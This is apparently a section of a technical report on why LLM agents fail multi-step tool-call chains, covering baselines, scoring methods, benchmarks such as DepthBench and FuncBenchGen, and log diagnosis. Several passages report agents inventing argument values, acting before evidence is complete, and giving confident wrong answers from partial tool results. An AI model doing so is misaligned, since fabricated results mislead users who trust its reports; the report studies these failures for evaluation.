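Many tool calls need little reasoning, so the effect on them may be small, but it is not necessarily zero. A tester can check by adding prompts that ask for the same number of calls as the chains do, but with the calls unrelated to each other. If the model does as badly on those prompts as on the chains, the failures come from the amount of work, not from passing results between calls.

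Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, ran a control of this kind with grade-school maths problems. They joined 1,200 pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second, and measured the gap between the joint score and the baseline:

Δ = *S*(joint) − *S*₁ × *S*₂

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores on the first and second problems alone. Most of the models Hosseini and colleagues tested fell short of the baseline. In four families with a cheap and an expensive version, the cheap model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large, although the two did about equally well on single problems. To find the cause, they compared three scores on the second problem: alone, after an unrelated first problem, and after a first problem that the model had solved and whose answer it needed. The unrelated problem lowered scores only slightly.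 The models struggled mainly when they had to use the earlier answer.

### Working through DepthBench

DepthBench shows how much we can learn about a tool benchmark from the baseline. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote 163 executable, deterministic tools. The benchmark has 1,710 requests, 766 of them in the test set, with depths from zero to six. At depth zero, none of the available tools can answer the request, so the right response is to make no call. The distractors are hard to rule out because their schemas and output types are similar to those of the tools the task needs.

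The paper compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B, including one with a pass-or-fail reward that depended only on whether the reply had a valid format and a correct final answer. The table gives scores by depth for the model trained with this reward, the untrained model and GPT-5. Kulkarni and colleagues did not calculate baselines, so the ones in brackets are this report's own, calculated by raising each model's single-call score to the power of the depth.

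| Depth | Qwen3-8B, pass-or-fail reward | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, untrained, three examples in prompt | GPT-5, three examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.38% | 48.54% | 85.25% | 90.11% |
| 2 | 1.25% (89%) | 0% (24%) | 72.12% (73%) | 96.36% (81%) |
| 3 | 3.33% (84%) | 0% (11%) | 59.55% (62%) | 97.28% (73%) |
| 4 | 0% (79%) | 0% (6%) | 69.57% (53%) | 87.59% (66%) |
| 5 | 0% (75%) | 0% (3%) | 57.50% (45%) | 95.00% (59%) |
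| 6 | 0% (71%) | 0% (1%) | 50.25% (38%) | 60.00% (54%) |

The bracketed figures are slightly too high for tasks that branch, since those can need more calls than their depth.

The scores in the deeper rows come from very few tasks. The paper does not give group sizes, but its percentages fit 480 single-call tasks, then 95, 75, 45, 10 and 10 tasks at depths two to six. At depths five and six, one task changes the score by ten points, and a score of 50% could easily have been 20% or 80%. At depth two, the uncertainty is about nine points either way, and the 1.25% is roughly one solved task.

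Accumulated error cannot explain the first column. If each call succeeds 94.38% of the time, two calls should both succeed at least 88.8% of the time, however their errors overlap. This model's overall score of 66.15% looks respectable only because more than two thirds of the test tasks need one call or none.

The model practised chains in training and gained almost nothing from it, so the collapse is still not a clear example of failing on new combinations. When the reward also credited valid and executable calls, the same model scored at least 90% at every depth. It's also unclear what the model did wrong. A model would score about 94% at depth one and almost nothing at greater depths if it had learned to stop after one good call, or if it tried to write chains but linked the calls incorrectly.

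The untrained model's results raise the same doubt. It solves no chains without examples, but with three worked examples in the prompt it scores 72.12% at depth two, almost exactly the baseline. It scores slightly below the baseline at depth three and above it at depths four to six. Either the examples gave the model the ability to chain calls, or it could already chain them and the examples showed it how to write the answer.

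The second explanation looks more likely. The examples also raised the single-call score from 48.54% to 85.25%, and a single call involves no combining. When a request needs several calls in order, the system prompt that Kulkarni and colleagues print lets the model either write a whole nested plan or work call by call. DepthBench tests a single reply, so a model that worked call by call would probably get no credit for a correct first call and would score zero at every depth above one, whatever its ability.

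Kulkarni and colleagues interpret the result differently. They say the examples demonstrate each type of structure and so steer the model towards valid combinations, which would mean the examples supplied more than a format. An easy way to help settle this would be to run the untrained model's first call, return the result, and let the model continue. If it then finished many of the chains, the zeros would reflect the format of the test.

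GPT-5 beats its baseline at every depth, and it does better on two-call chains than on single calls. A chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest call, so the second result would be impossible if the single-call tasks were the parts of the chains. But DepthBench's single-call tasks are separate requests, and some may be harder or more ambiguous than the calls inside the chains. This makes all the baselines in the table less reliable, although no plausible mismatch could explain the gap between 89% and 1.25%.

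### Corrected histories and the model's own

The baseline compares a whole chain with calls made alone. To examine each call inside the chain, a tester can score the same step under two conditions. Free-running scoring lets the model continue from its own history, including its mistakes. If the travel agent looks up the wrong flight and gets Oslo instead of Lisbon, it then checks the weather in Oslo. Teacher-forced scoring gives the model a correct history before each step, so it sees the record for Lisbon and is scored only on its next call.

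Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, define three quantities for a step *t*:

- *p*ₜ is the probability that the call is correct after a correct history (teacher-forced).
- *g*ₜ is the probability that it is correct in the model's own run (free-running).
- *L*ₜ = 1 − *g*ₜ/*p*ₜ is the share of the model's ability at that step that its own earlier mistakes destroy.

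Their tasks are artificial. Each tool takes a whole number and returns another, calculated with constants that the schema doesn't reveal. The model has to pass on the number it just received, and a rule says which tool comes next depending on whether that number is odd or even. A wrong choice of tool therefore produces a wrong number, which can change which tool is right at the next step. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, pooled over all the steps of tasks at each depth:

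| Depth | *p* (teacher-forced) | *g* (free-running) | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

At depth six, the model gets 57.2% of calls right when given a correct history and 17.9% in its own runs, so its earlier mistakes reduce its accuracy by more than two thirds.

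Most of that loss is accumulated error, not a failure to combine calls. Under the scoring used here, a step counts as correct in a free run only if every earlier step was correct too, so *g*ₜ is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ. That is the independence baseline again, calculated from success rates inside the chain. If every step had a rate of 0.572, the average over six steps would be 21%, close to the 18% observed. The decline in *p* itself, from 0.700 at depth one to 0.572 at depth six, is better evidence of trouble with chains, because the history is correct and earlier mistakes can't cause it. Noorain and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing context.

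Short chains hide the effect of errors on later calls, because an error on the final call has no later calls to affect. Six of the seven errors that Llama 3.3 70B made at depth four came on the last call, so the model seemed unaffected by its own mistakes. At depth six, *L* was 0.19, though this estimate came from only 12 tasks.

### Why exact matching hides recovery

An agent's usefulness depends partly on whether it notices and recovers from a mistake, or at least continues sensibly afterwards. Noorain and colleagues set out to measure this and found that their scoring rule determined the result in advance.

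They had compared each call with one reference solution. If the reference passes the number 4,210 to the third call, but the model chose the wrong tool at the second step and received 6,873, the third call counts as correct only if it contains 4,210. The model has never seen that number and cannot calculate it, because the constants inside the tools are hidden. It could apply the odd-or-even rule correctly to 6,873 and still be marked wrong at every remaining step. Of the 869 steps that followed an error, none matched the reference. Of the 580 that had a further step after them, none led back to the reference, and lucky guesses would have produced only about 0.006 matches. The data would therefore be the same whether the model corrected itself a fifth of the time or never.

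Fitting a statistical model does not help separate a failure to combine calls from accumulated error. Noorain and colleagues fitted one to estimate how badly an error harms later calls, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring rule had set the true value at exactly 1, but the estimates for two language models were 0.92 and 0.73, and none of the usual checks on the fit showed a problem.

To fix this, they give a call credit if it is the right continuation from the value the model holds, even if that value is wrong. They applied this scoring to the responses they had already saved. Steps with no earlier error got the same score as before, as expected. After an error, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 15% of its accuracy and Allam 2 7B, another small model, lost about 32%, where exact matching had put both losses at 100%. An early mistake does make later calls somewhat worse, but in these tasks most of the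 apparent loss came from grading against numbers the model had no way to obtain.

Under the new score, a model can do well on every call and still give the user the weather in Oslo, the wrong city, so the tester also has to report the success rate on whole tasks. Exact matching is also less of a problem when an agent can correct its mistakes. If a travel agent repeats the flight lookup with the right number, it will receive the right city, and a grader that checks only the final answer would give it credit.

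This was a small study of artificial tasks, run on a free hosting service that limited how many tasks each model received. Five models produced usable data, each on 49 to 273 tasks. Three of them made too few mistakes to measure much, and one of those, Qwen3.6 27B, made none in 298 free-running steps. Allam tended to pick the opposite tool from the one the rule required, so its results show little about chaining. Noorain and colleagues did not run four of their planned conditions, including one in which the model had to transform a value before passing it on, which real chains often require.

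### Baselines that do not match the chain

*CompToolBench* (Rahmaan, 2026) defines a "composition gap" for tool use as the score on single calls minus the score on more complex tasks. The benchmark has 200 tasks on 106 simulated tools. Average leaderboard scores are 40.0% on single calls, 58.0% on two-call chains, 67.3% on independent parallel calls and 34.2% on graphs that branch and merge. All 18 entries score higher on two-call chains than on single calls. The average gap between single calls and graphs is only 5.8 points, and it is negative for some entries. Llama 3.1 8B on the hosting service Groq, for example, scores 27.1% on single calls and 76.0% on graphs, a gap of −48.9 points.

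The levels contain different tasks, and the single-call tasks are evidently harder for some reason unrelated to combining calls, so the results don't show that models find two dependent calls easier than one. The score also blends several measures, including the share of expected steps that the model completed. A chain can therefore earn partial credit, and multiplying per-call success rates no longer predicts its score. The same Llama model has a gap of −15.1 on a second service and +10.1 when run locally, so the software around the model seems to matter more here than its ability to combine calls.

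*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mismatch by splitting every question into its two steps. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical tools. The first step alone asks which items are electrical. The second names those items and asks for the total, so the model is given the correct answer to the first step (teacher forcing). The models answer in text and call no tools.

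Sixteen models solved both steps separately for 80% of the questions on average, but only 51% of the joined questions. Across all 61 models tested, the medians were nearly 75% and 42%. People with no special training solved both steps for 78.9% of the questions and the joined version for 82.8%, so joining the steps did not make the questions unclear. Adding the irrelevant numbers to the first step lowered most models' scores, but by much less than joining the steps did.

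The drop depends heavily on which steps are joined. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the same models had a gap of less than one point. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions, they solved both steps separately 53% of the time and the whole question 52% of the time. They solved each step 69% of the time, so multiplying the two accuracies would give a baseline of 48%. Checking both steps on each question gives 53% instead because the errors overlapped slightly.

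This kind of measurement goes back to Press and colleagues, who introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that needed two facts each, and found that the models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test on newer models. Among examples where a model got every step right, GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined questions, and o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, failed 18%. Most of their models had to answer without writing down the intermediate result. An agent that works call by call has that result in its context, so these figures probably overstate the problem for tool chains.

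The two ways of calculating the gap can also disagree. Alazraki and colleagues subtract one percentage from the other, while Khandelwal and Pavlick take the questions where the model gets both steps right separately and report the share it fails when the steps are joined. Suppose a model gets any step right 90% of the time, purely at random, and has no trouble combining steps. It gets both separate steps right on 81% of questions and the joined version right on 81%, so subtraction gives a gap of zero. But because its errors are random, it also fails the joined version of 19% of the questions where it got both steps right separately, so the second method wrongly gives a gap of 19%.

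Repeating each step several times reduces this problem. *Composition Collapse* (2026) added a check that the model reliably knew the underlying facts, which removed 15–44% of the cases that the usual method would have accepted as fair tests of combining. This lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model, so unreliable knowledge explained some but not most of the measured gap.

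A final step that is too hard can also look like a failure to combine if it is never tested alone. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave six models 354 maths problems, each with a list of intermediate steps. For 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every listed step alone but not the whole problem, even when given the list and all the intermediate answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%. These percentages don't describe maths problems in general, because Wang and colleagues selected problems that an 8-billion-parameter model could solve in parts but not as a whole. They also left the final step, which turns the intermediate answers into the solution, out of the single-step tests, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. What they call a composition gap may therefore include final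 steps that were too hard for the model. In a chain of tool calls, a tester can avoid this by giving the model the correct inputs for the last call and checking that call alone.

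## Finding where a chain of calls breaks

The independence baseline can show that an agent fails more chains than its separate mistakes explain, but not which call went wrong. To find that call, the tester has to read the log, which records every call in order with its arguments and result. A failure often becomes visible only after the original mistake. For example, an agent that picks the wrong tool will then fill in that tool's arguments, and a grader that compares the call with the correct one may report wrong arguments. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on single calls after making tool names and descriptions more confusing. In 35% of the failures, the visible error was not the original one.

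### The order of checks

The tester first draws the dependency graph of a correct solution, then goes through the log from the first call and asks the same questions about each one:

1. Has the log already produced every value that this call needs?
2. Does the task need this tool?
3. Does each argument come from the right earlier result, and from its latest version?
4. Is each value in the type, unit and format that the tool expects?
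5. Is the result correct?

The order matters because a "no" makes the later questions pointless. For example, if a temperature is for the wrong city, its unit doesn't matter. The first four questions can usually be answered from the log, the graph and the schemas, but the fifth needs evidence from outside the log.

| Failure | Sign in the log | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A needed call left out | An argument that appears in no earlier result, or an answer that comes too soon | Add the missing call and its result to the history and let the agent continue |
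| The wrong tool among similar ones | A valid call to a tool outside the graph | Remove the rival tool or reword its description, then rerun |
| A stale or wrong earlier value | An argument that matches an earlier result, but not the right one | Put in the right value and continue from there |
| A value lost where branches merge | A call with several inputs, only some of them right | Restate the missing value just before the call |
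| An output that does not fit the next input | The right value in the wrong form, often followed by an error or an absurd result | Convert the value by hand and continue |
| An unnoticed tool error | Correct calls throughout, but one false or incomplete result | Repeat the call, or get the value from another source |

The first "no" is not always the cause of the failure, since agents sometimes recover. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a language model to find the critical step in a failed run. The model is instructed to prefer the first mistake the agent made when it had enough information to proceed correctly, and to ignore later steps that only spread the mistake.

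The best way to confirm a diagnosis is to repair the suspected step and see whether the task then succeeds, which amounts to teacher-forced scoring of everything after that step. Zheng and colleagues checked 98 failures this way. Correcting the step they had identified would have fixed all 48 cases with a single error, 23 of the 28 in which one error had caused others, and none of the 22 with several independent errors. If a repaired run still fails, the tester should therefore read the new log from the repair onwards before deciding that the diagnosis was wrong.

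### One faulty log, call by call

Suppose that a traveller is flying to Lisbon and then taking a train to a hotel in Porto. They give the agent their flight number and hotel booking number, and ask for the temperature in Fahrenheit where they land. It is 24°C in Lisbon, so the right answer is 75°F. The agent answers 66°F, and its log looks like this:

| Call | Tool | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
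| 1 | Flight lookup | XY204 | city: LIS, arrival: 14:05 |
| 2 | Weather check | LIS | error: city not found |
| 3 | Hotel lookup | H-2207 | city: Porto, check-in: 16:00 |
| 4 | Weather check | Porto | 19 |
| 5 | Unit converter | 19 | 66.2 |

Call 1 passes every check. Call 2 uses the right tool and the right value, but fails the fourth check because the weather tool takes a city name and the flight record contains an airport code. Call 3 fails the second check because the question doesn't involve the hotel. Call 4 uses the right tool with a city from the wrong record, so it fails the third check. Call 5 is correct for the number it received.

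The failure now has three possible causes. The tester could change the argument of call 2 to "Lisbon" and let the agent continue, to see whether the airport code was enough to cause the failure. A second experiment would keep call 2 unchanged and make the error message more helpful, for example by adding that the tool needs a full city name. If the agent then retries with "Lisbon", its main weakness is recovering from vague errors.

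Under the rule in *TRAJDEBUG*, the critical step depends on the schema. If the schema required a city's name, the agent could have avoided the mistake at call 2. If it required only a text string, the first avoidable mistake was at call 3, where the agent looked for another city when it could have worked out that LIS means Lisbon.

### Two tests of long chains

Most measurements of how often these failures occur come from artificial tasks, where the tester knows the correct graph. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, which generates tasks from invented functions. The model gets a list of functions with names like `func_yep`, some starting values and a target value to find, but not the dependency graph. It has to work out which outputs fit which inputs from the types and subtypes in the schemas. A function returns the right number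 if its inputs are right, and otherwise returns a random wrong number with no error message.

GPT-5, the strongest of the seven models tested, solved 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 calls, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If its calls had been as reliable in the longer tasks as in the 5-call ones, it would have solved about 53% of the 10-call tasks and 28% of the 20-call tasks. Accumulated error therefore explains much of the decline, but calls also failed more often in the longer tasks.

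The shape of the graph also mattered. On tasks requiring 10 calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% when nine calls all fed the last one (a depth of two), but less than 30% at depths of about five to nine. GPT-5 and two other models did slightly better when the calls formed a single line, or nearly did, than on somewhat shallower branching graphs.

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 270 escape-room puzzles, each with 5 to 25 linked tools and items. The tools run real functions, such as decoding a message or finding the shortest path through a network, and some stay hidden until an earlier call reveals them. After a wrong call, the agent is told which arguments were wrong. People solved 98.3% of the smallest puzzles and 80.0% of the largest. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the largest puzzles, fell from 90.0% to 60.0%, GPT-5.4's from 96.7% to 43.3%,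 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 91.7% to 13.3%. Only 30 puzzles were of the largest size, so the scores on them are uncertain by well over ten points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 82% of the steps in 20-node puzzles but solved only 60% of the puzzles. Guo and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models struggle with passing results along a chain, not with single calls. The gap fits that explanation, but one very hard step could also cause it by blocking every step that depends on it.

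### A needed call left out

In FuncBenchGen, the most common fault in every model was calling a function with a value the model did not yet have. This accounted for 79.6% of GPT-5's 6,054 faulty calls and 67–81% of the other models'. In one run, GPT-5 never called two of the functions it needed and tried the target function twice with unrelated values. These are percentages of calls, not tasks, so an agent that leaves out one function and then guesses five times adds five faults to the total.

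AgentEscapeBench has a similar measure, the share of dependent calls that a model makes before it has all the inputs. For most models this was under 9% in 5-node puzzles. In 20-node puzzles it was 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.1% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

An invented argument is the easiest sign of a break in the chain to search for automatically. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes tests in which models made up plausible values for missing arguments when they should have asked the user.

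In office and shopping software, the call an agent leaves out is often a check the user never mentioned. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 47 tasks in simulated messaging, shopping, flight and other applications with more than 300 tools. Agents often assumed the software was in a clean state. One agent added an item to a shopping cart and checked out without noticing that the cart already held a banana. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.31% of the tasks, while three volunteers using the same tools and instructions completed 93.61%.

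When a model leaves out a call, the tester should first check that the model was shown the tool. Some harnesses save space by showing only the tools whose descriptions best match the request, but a request to send a message may not resemble the description of a tool that unblocks a contact, even when the message cannot be sent without it. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 best matches, its score fell from 55.31% to 13.47%. Letting it search for tools as it worked raised the score to 36.88%.

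Newer models still act too early. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must confirm the duplicate before issuing the refund. Claude Opus 5 made the right decision in 97.7% of cases when it only had to judge a proposed action, but it succeeded in 60.3% when it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action. Across the models, many failures came from acting before the evidence was complete or giving up the investigation too soon. Once an agent had the evidence, it usually carried out a single action correctly.

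### The wrong tool among similar ones

A few tools that could plausibly fit are a bigger problem than a long list of tools. In FuncBenchGen, irrelevant functions lowered every model's performance when they could accept a value from the correct chain. Irrelevant functions with no such link had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did slightly better with them than without. In the travel example, a model would be much more likely to call the hotel lookup by mistake than a calendar tool, because the hotel lookup returns a city, just as the flight lookup does.

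FuncBenchGen probably exaggerates the problem, since names like `func_yep` don't describe what the functions do. With more ordinary tools, Zheng and colleagues found an average success rate of 97.9% on unaltered single calls and 91.8% when they disguised tool names, made descriptions vaguer or made similar tools harder to tell apart. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 89.1% of the failures these changes caused.

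Better names can fix such errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini 30 tasks with altered tool names, and it solved 21. When they added clear alternative names next to the altered ones, it solved all 30. For another set of failures, they told the model to reason step by step about the arguments, but the score stayed at 21 of 30. Many of those failures had looked like wrong arguments, but the model had chosen the wrong tool.

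### A stale or wrong earlier value

A value can be valid but out of date. If the traveller changes flights during the conversation, the log will contain two flight records, and the agent may take the city from the old one. A schema check won't detect this because both cities are valid text, so the tester has to trace each argument back to the result it came from.

In FuncBenchGen, 20.4% of GPT-5's faulty calls failed because they used an incorrect value, compared with 18–33% for the other models. Some of these values probably came from earlier mistakes, so the percentages include both new errors and earlier ones that the model passed on.

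As a simple remedy, Maekawa and colleagues made each function return its usual output together with a list of every value the model had found so far, including the wrong ones. The list contained nothing new, but it raised GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required calls from 62.5% to 81.3%. GPT-5 must therefore have failed some tasks even though every value it needed was already in its context. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little from the list or did slightly worse. Developers could add such a list to real tools without changing the model.

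Guo and colleagues measured how often the arguments of a dependent call came from the outputs meant to supply them. In 5-node puzzles the share was 77–90% for most models. In 20-node puzzles it was 52.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and less than 20% for the weaker models. The measure includes repeated guesses, so the 48.0% does not mean that Opus loses half of its values. Opus made about 101 calls per 20-node puzzle, when 37 would have been enough, and still solved 71% of the puzzles.

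### A value lost where branches merge

In one FuncBenchGen run, GPT-5's ninth call needed three inputs. The model used two correct values but took the third from an irrelevant function, although its fifth call had already returned the correct value. A tester who looked only at the most recent result would miss this error, so the third check has to cover every arrow that leads into the call.

How much merging itself adds to the difficulty is unclear. GPT-5 did best in FuncBenchGen when nine results fed a single call, the most merging a ten-call task allows, but it could get all nine directly from its starting values. Lin and colleagues scored straight chains and branching graphs separately. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, completed 60.6% of the chains and 65.9% of the branching tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in its own harness, completed 65.2% of the chains and 59.1% of the branching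 tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so these small gaps don't show which shape is harder.

Agents have more trouble with branches that return conflicting or incomplete results. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks that can all be solved even though their tools are unreliable. GPT-5.4 solved only 35.0% of the tasks that required it to reconcile several sources.

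### An output that does not fit the next input

Formats and units need separate checks. A wrong format often produces an error, as the airport code did in the faulty log, but a wrong unit usually doesn't, because a number like 24 is a valid temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the weather service switched to Fahrenheit without updating its documentation, the agent would send 75.2 to the converter and tell the traveller that it was 167°F in Lisbon, which is absurd enough to make the mistake easy to spot.

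On ToolBench-X, GPT-5.4 solved 72.7% of tasks in which a tool's output had changed in appearance, for example because a unit had been added or the value was wrapped in another field. It solved 51.8% of tasks in which a tool no longer matched its documentation because of changes such as renamed fields, different types or different units. Agents can usually find a value that looks different from what they expected, but they have more trouble noticing that its meaning has changed.

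Strong models also compare values that aren't comparable, even when the tools work as documented. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gave models a task that asked whether the percentage growth in engaged users exceeded the growth in average session duration. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the percentage growth in engaged users with the latest session duration instead of its growth. Every tool result was correct, so only checking the units would have caught the mistake.

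*VAKRA* (2026) compares two styles of tool interface. In one, a model that picked the right tool usually got the argument names and values right too. In the other, errors occurred at every stage and were especially common in choosing argument values. How developers divide a task into tools therefore affects which check finds the most failures.

### A tool error that the agent passes on

Tools can fail openly, with an error message, or silently, by returning a false result that looks normal. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two using recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows. They stopped each run at one result and let ten models continue from three versions of it: the correct value, a plausible false value, and an open failure.

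| Model | Correct value | Open failure | False value | Noticed the false value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |

The first three columns of figures are success rates on the whole task. The other eight models noticed only 21–26% of the false values.

The models could always have recovered by calling the original tool again, which would have returned the correct value. Few did, and only 87 of the 147 runs that repeated the call ended up with the correct value. Success rates were lowest when the false value appeared early in a workflow, averaging 30.9%, against 39.5% when it appeared late, though there were only 13 late cases. Telling models to question each result before using it made them notice more errors but barely improved their success rates, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing.

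Agents are especially likely to answer wrongly when a tool returns incomplete results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planted faults in the tools of four agents and graded 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. In 91% of runs with partial or garbled results, agents made the faulty call at most twice.

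A program can catch some of these answers by checking that the figures appear in a tool result or can be computed from one. Kaynar and colleagues combined such checks with a second model that supervised the agent, which cut wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of all runs. When the tool returned only part of the data, the improvement was smaller, from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a sum of half the rows can still be computed from what the tool returned. To find that kind of error, the tester needs an independent figure, such as the number of rows in the original table.

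Agents also need to be told that they can decline to give an answer. In tests on real services, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) attached warnings to suspicious results, but agents still tended to answer with a number. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

Agents also handle visible errors badly, mainly because they misjudge what has gone wrong. On ToolBench-X, the best model solved 51.3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. After the first failed call, the most common response was to retry the same tool, which helps with a temporary fault but not with a bad argument. On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues let five models try again after a failure. Ten extra rounds raised their scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of the problem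 raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The models could therefore solve most of the failed tasks once they knew what was wrong.

Most models did worse on ToolBench-X when a task needed more tools. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 44.2% on tasks with up to three tools to 31.8% on those with five or more. GPT-5.4 fell only from 44.2% to 42.2%, so longer tasks do not always make tool errors much more harmful. Most of these studies used planted errors, so they measure how agents respond to faulty tools, not how often tools fail in ordinary use. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* is an exception because it also measured silent failures in 15 real services.

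### Failures that recent models have outgrown

**Malformed calls** have almost disappeared from the strongest models. In FuncBenchGen, GPT-5 never called a function that did not exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. On ComplexMCP, Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude models made no syntax errors, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made more than six per task. *WorkBench Revisited* attributes the improvement to training for tool use and to software that forces a model's output to match the schema. It also found that current models no longer update the wrong calendar event or fail to find a free slot, and almost never email a made-up address. These mistakes were among the most common in early 2024.

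Such errors can still return when the tools are unfamiliar. On 20-node puzzles in AgentEscapeBench, GPT-5 left out a required argument about 11 times per puzzle. GPT-5.4 did so about once per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 about once every three puzzles.

**Long lists of tools** have also become less of a problem. On ComplexMCP, the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 dropped markedly as the list grew past 300 tools, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected.

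When a model gives up too early, it is harder to tell where the chain broke. On ComplexMCP, GPT-5.1 made 2.55 successful calls per task, against about 10 for the human volunteers, and solved 19.14% of the tasks. It often responded to a recoverable error with an apology. On ToolBench-X, models stopped immediately after the first error less than 12% of the time. The most common failure was to keep calling tools without fixing the problem.

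Two failures clearly persist in the newest models in these studies. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted on incomplete evidence, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed about two thirds or more of the false values that Zhang and colleagues planted.

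## Why skill at single calls does not guarantee skill at chains

A model that handles flight lookups and weather checks well separately can still take a city from the wrong record when it has to use the result of one call in the other. The agent's log can show this mistake but not why it happened. Most explanations that researchers have offered concern what the training covered. Single-call training may rarely or never have included the circumstances in which a model makes a call inside a chain.

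### What single-call accuracy can guarantee

He and colleagues use this idea to bound how often chains can fail. At each step of a task, a call is ready if the model already has every input it needs. The ready calls and their inputs make up the decision context. In the flight question, once the flight lookup has returned, the context is one ready call, a weather check for "SFO". A user who asks only for the weather at SFO creates the same context, so single-call training can cover this step of the chain.

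Let *q*ₖ be the share of the single-call training data that falls in context *k*, and let *e*ₖ be the probability that the model makes a mistake in that context. The single-call error rate is then ε = Σₖ *q*ₖ*e*ₖ. The same contexts occur at different rates in chains. Let *m*ₖ be the sum, over all steps of a chain, of the probability that the step occurs in context *k*, given that the model has made no mistake in earlier steps.

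A chain can fail only if the model makes a first mistake at some step. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all the steps, of the probability of a mistake at that step given none before it:

*P*(failure) ≤ Σₖ *m*ₖ*e*ₖ = Σₖ (*m*ₖ/*q*ₖ) × *q*ₖ*e*ₖ ≤ *C* × ε

The middle expression multiplies and divides by *q*ₖ, which leaves its value unchanged. The last expression replaces every ratio *m*ₖ/*q*ₖ with the largest, *C*, which He and colleagues call the coverage factor. *C* is large when a context that is common in chains is rare in single-call training.

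Suppose that chains have six steps, that the model gets 2% of single calls wrong, and that each context makes up the same share of the training calls as of the calls in chains. Each *m*ₖ is then six times *q*ₖ, so *C* is 6 and at most 12% of chains fail. The independence baseline predicts 11.4%, but the bound holds even if the errors are not independent. *C* is never smaller than the number of steps, so the bound cannot guarantee this model a failure rate below 12% on six-step chains.

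Suppose flight records always give the city as an airport code, and weather checks with airport codes make up only 1% of the single-call training data. If we treat these checks as one context, it comes up once in every flight-to-weather chain, so *C* is at least 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. With a 2% error rate, the bound is at least 200%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. The chains may still succeed, since the model may handle codes as well as it handles names. But if it got every code wrong and everything else right, it would score 99% on single calls and fail every chain.

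He and colleagues prove that single-call accuracy alone cannot guarantee success on chains of every length. In their example, a model must insert the numbers 1 to *T* into a list, in order. A model that gets only the last insertion wrong has a single-call error rate of 1/*T*, or 2% for a chain of 50 steps, but it fails the task every time.

The proof assumes that a model is equally likely to make a mistake in a given context whether that context appears alone or inside a chain. He and colleagues call the resulting guarantee optimistic because it does not account for any difficulty caused by the longer prompt. Noorain and colleagues' results suggest that this difficulty exists, because their model became less accurate per call in deeper tasks even when the history was correct.

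The proof also requires the training data to include every context that appears in chains. Taken literally, "SFO" and "LIS" are different contexts, so the guarantee no longer holds if a chain includes even one city missing from training. Applying the bound therefore requires grouping similar contexts, as in the airport-code example, but the theory includes no rule for doing so. *C* is probably more useful as a reminder to look for contexts that are always present in chains but rare in training than as a number to calculate.

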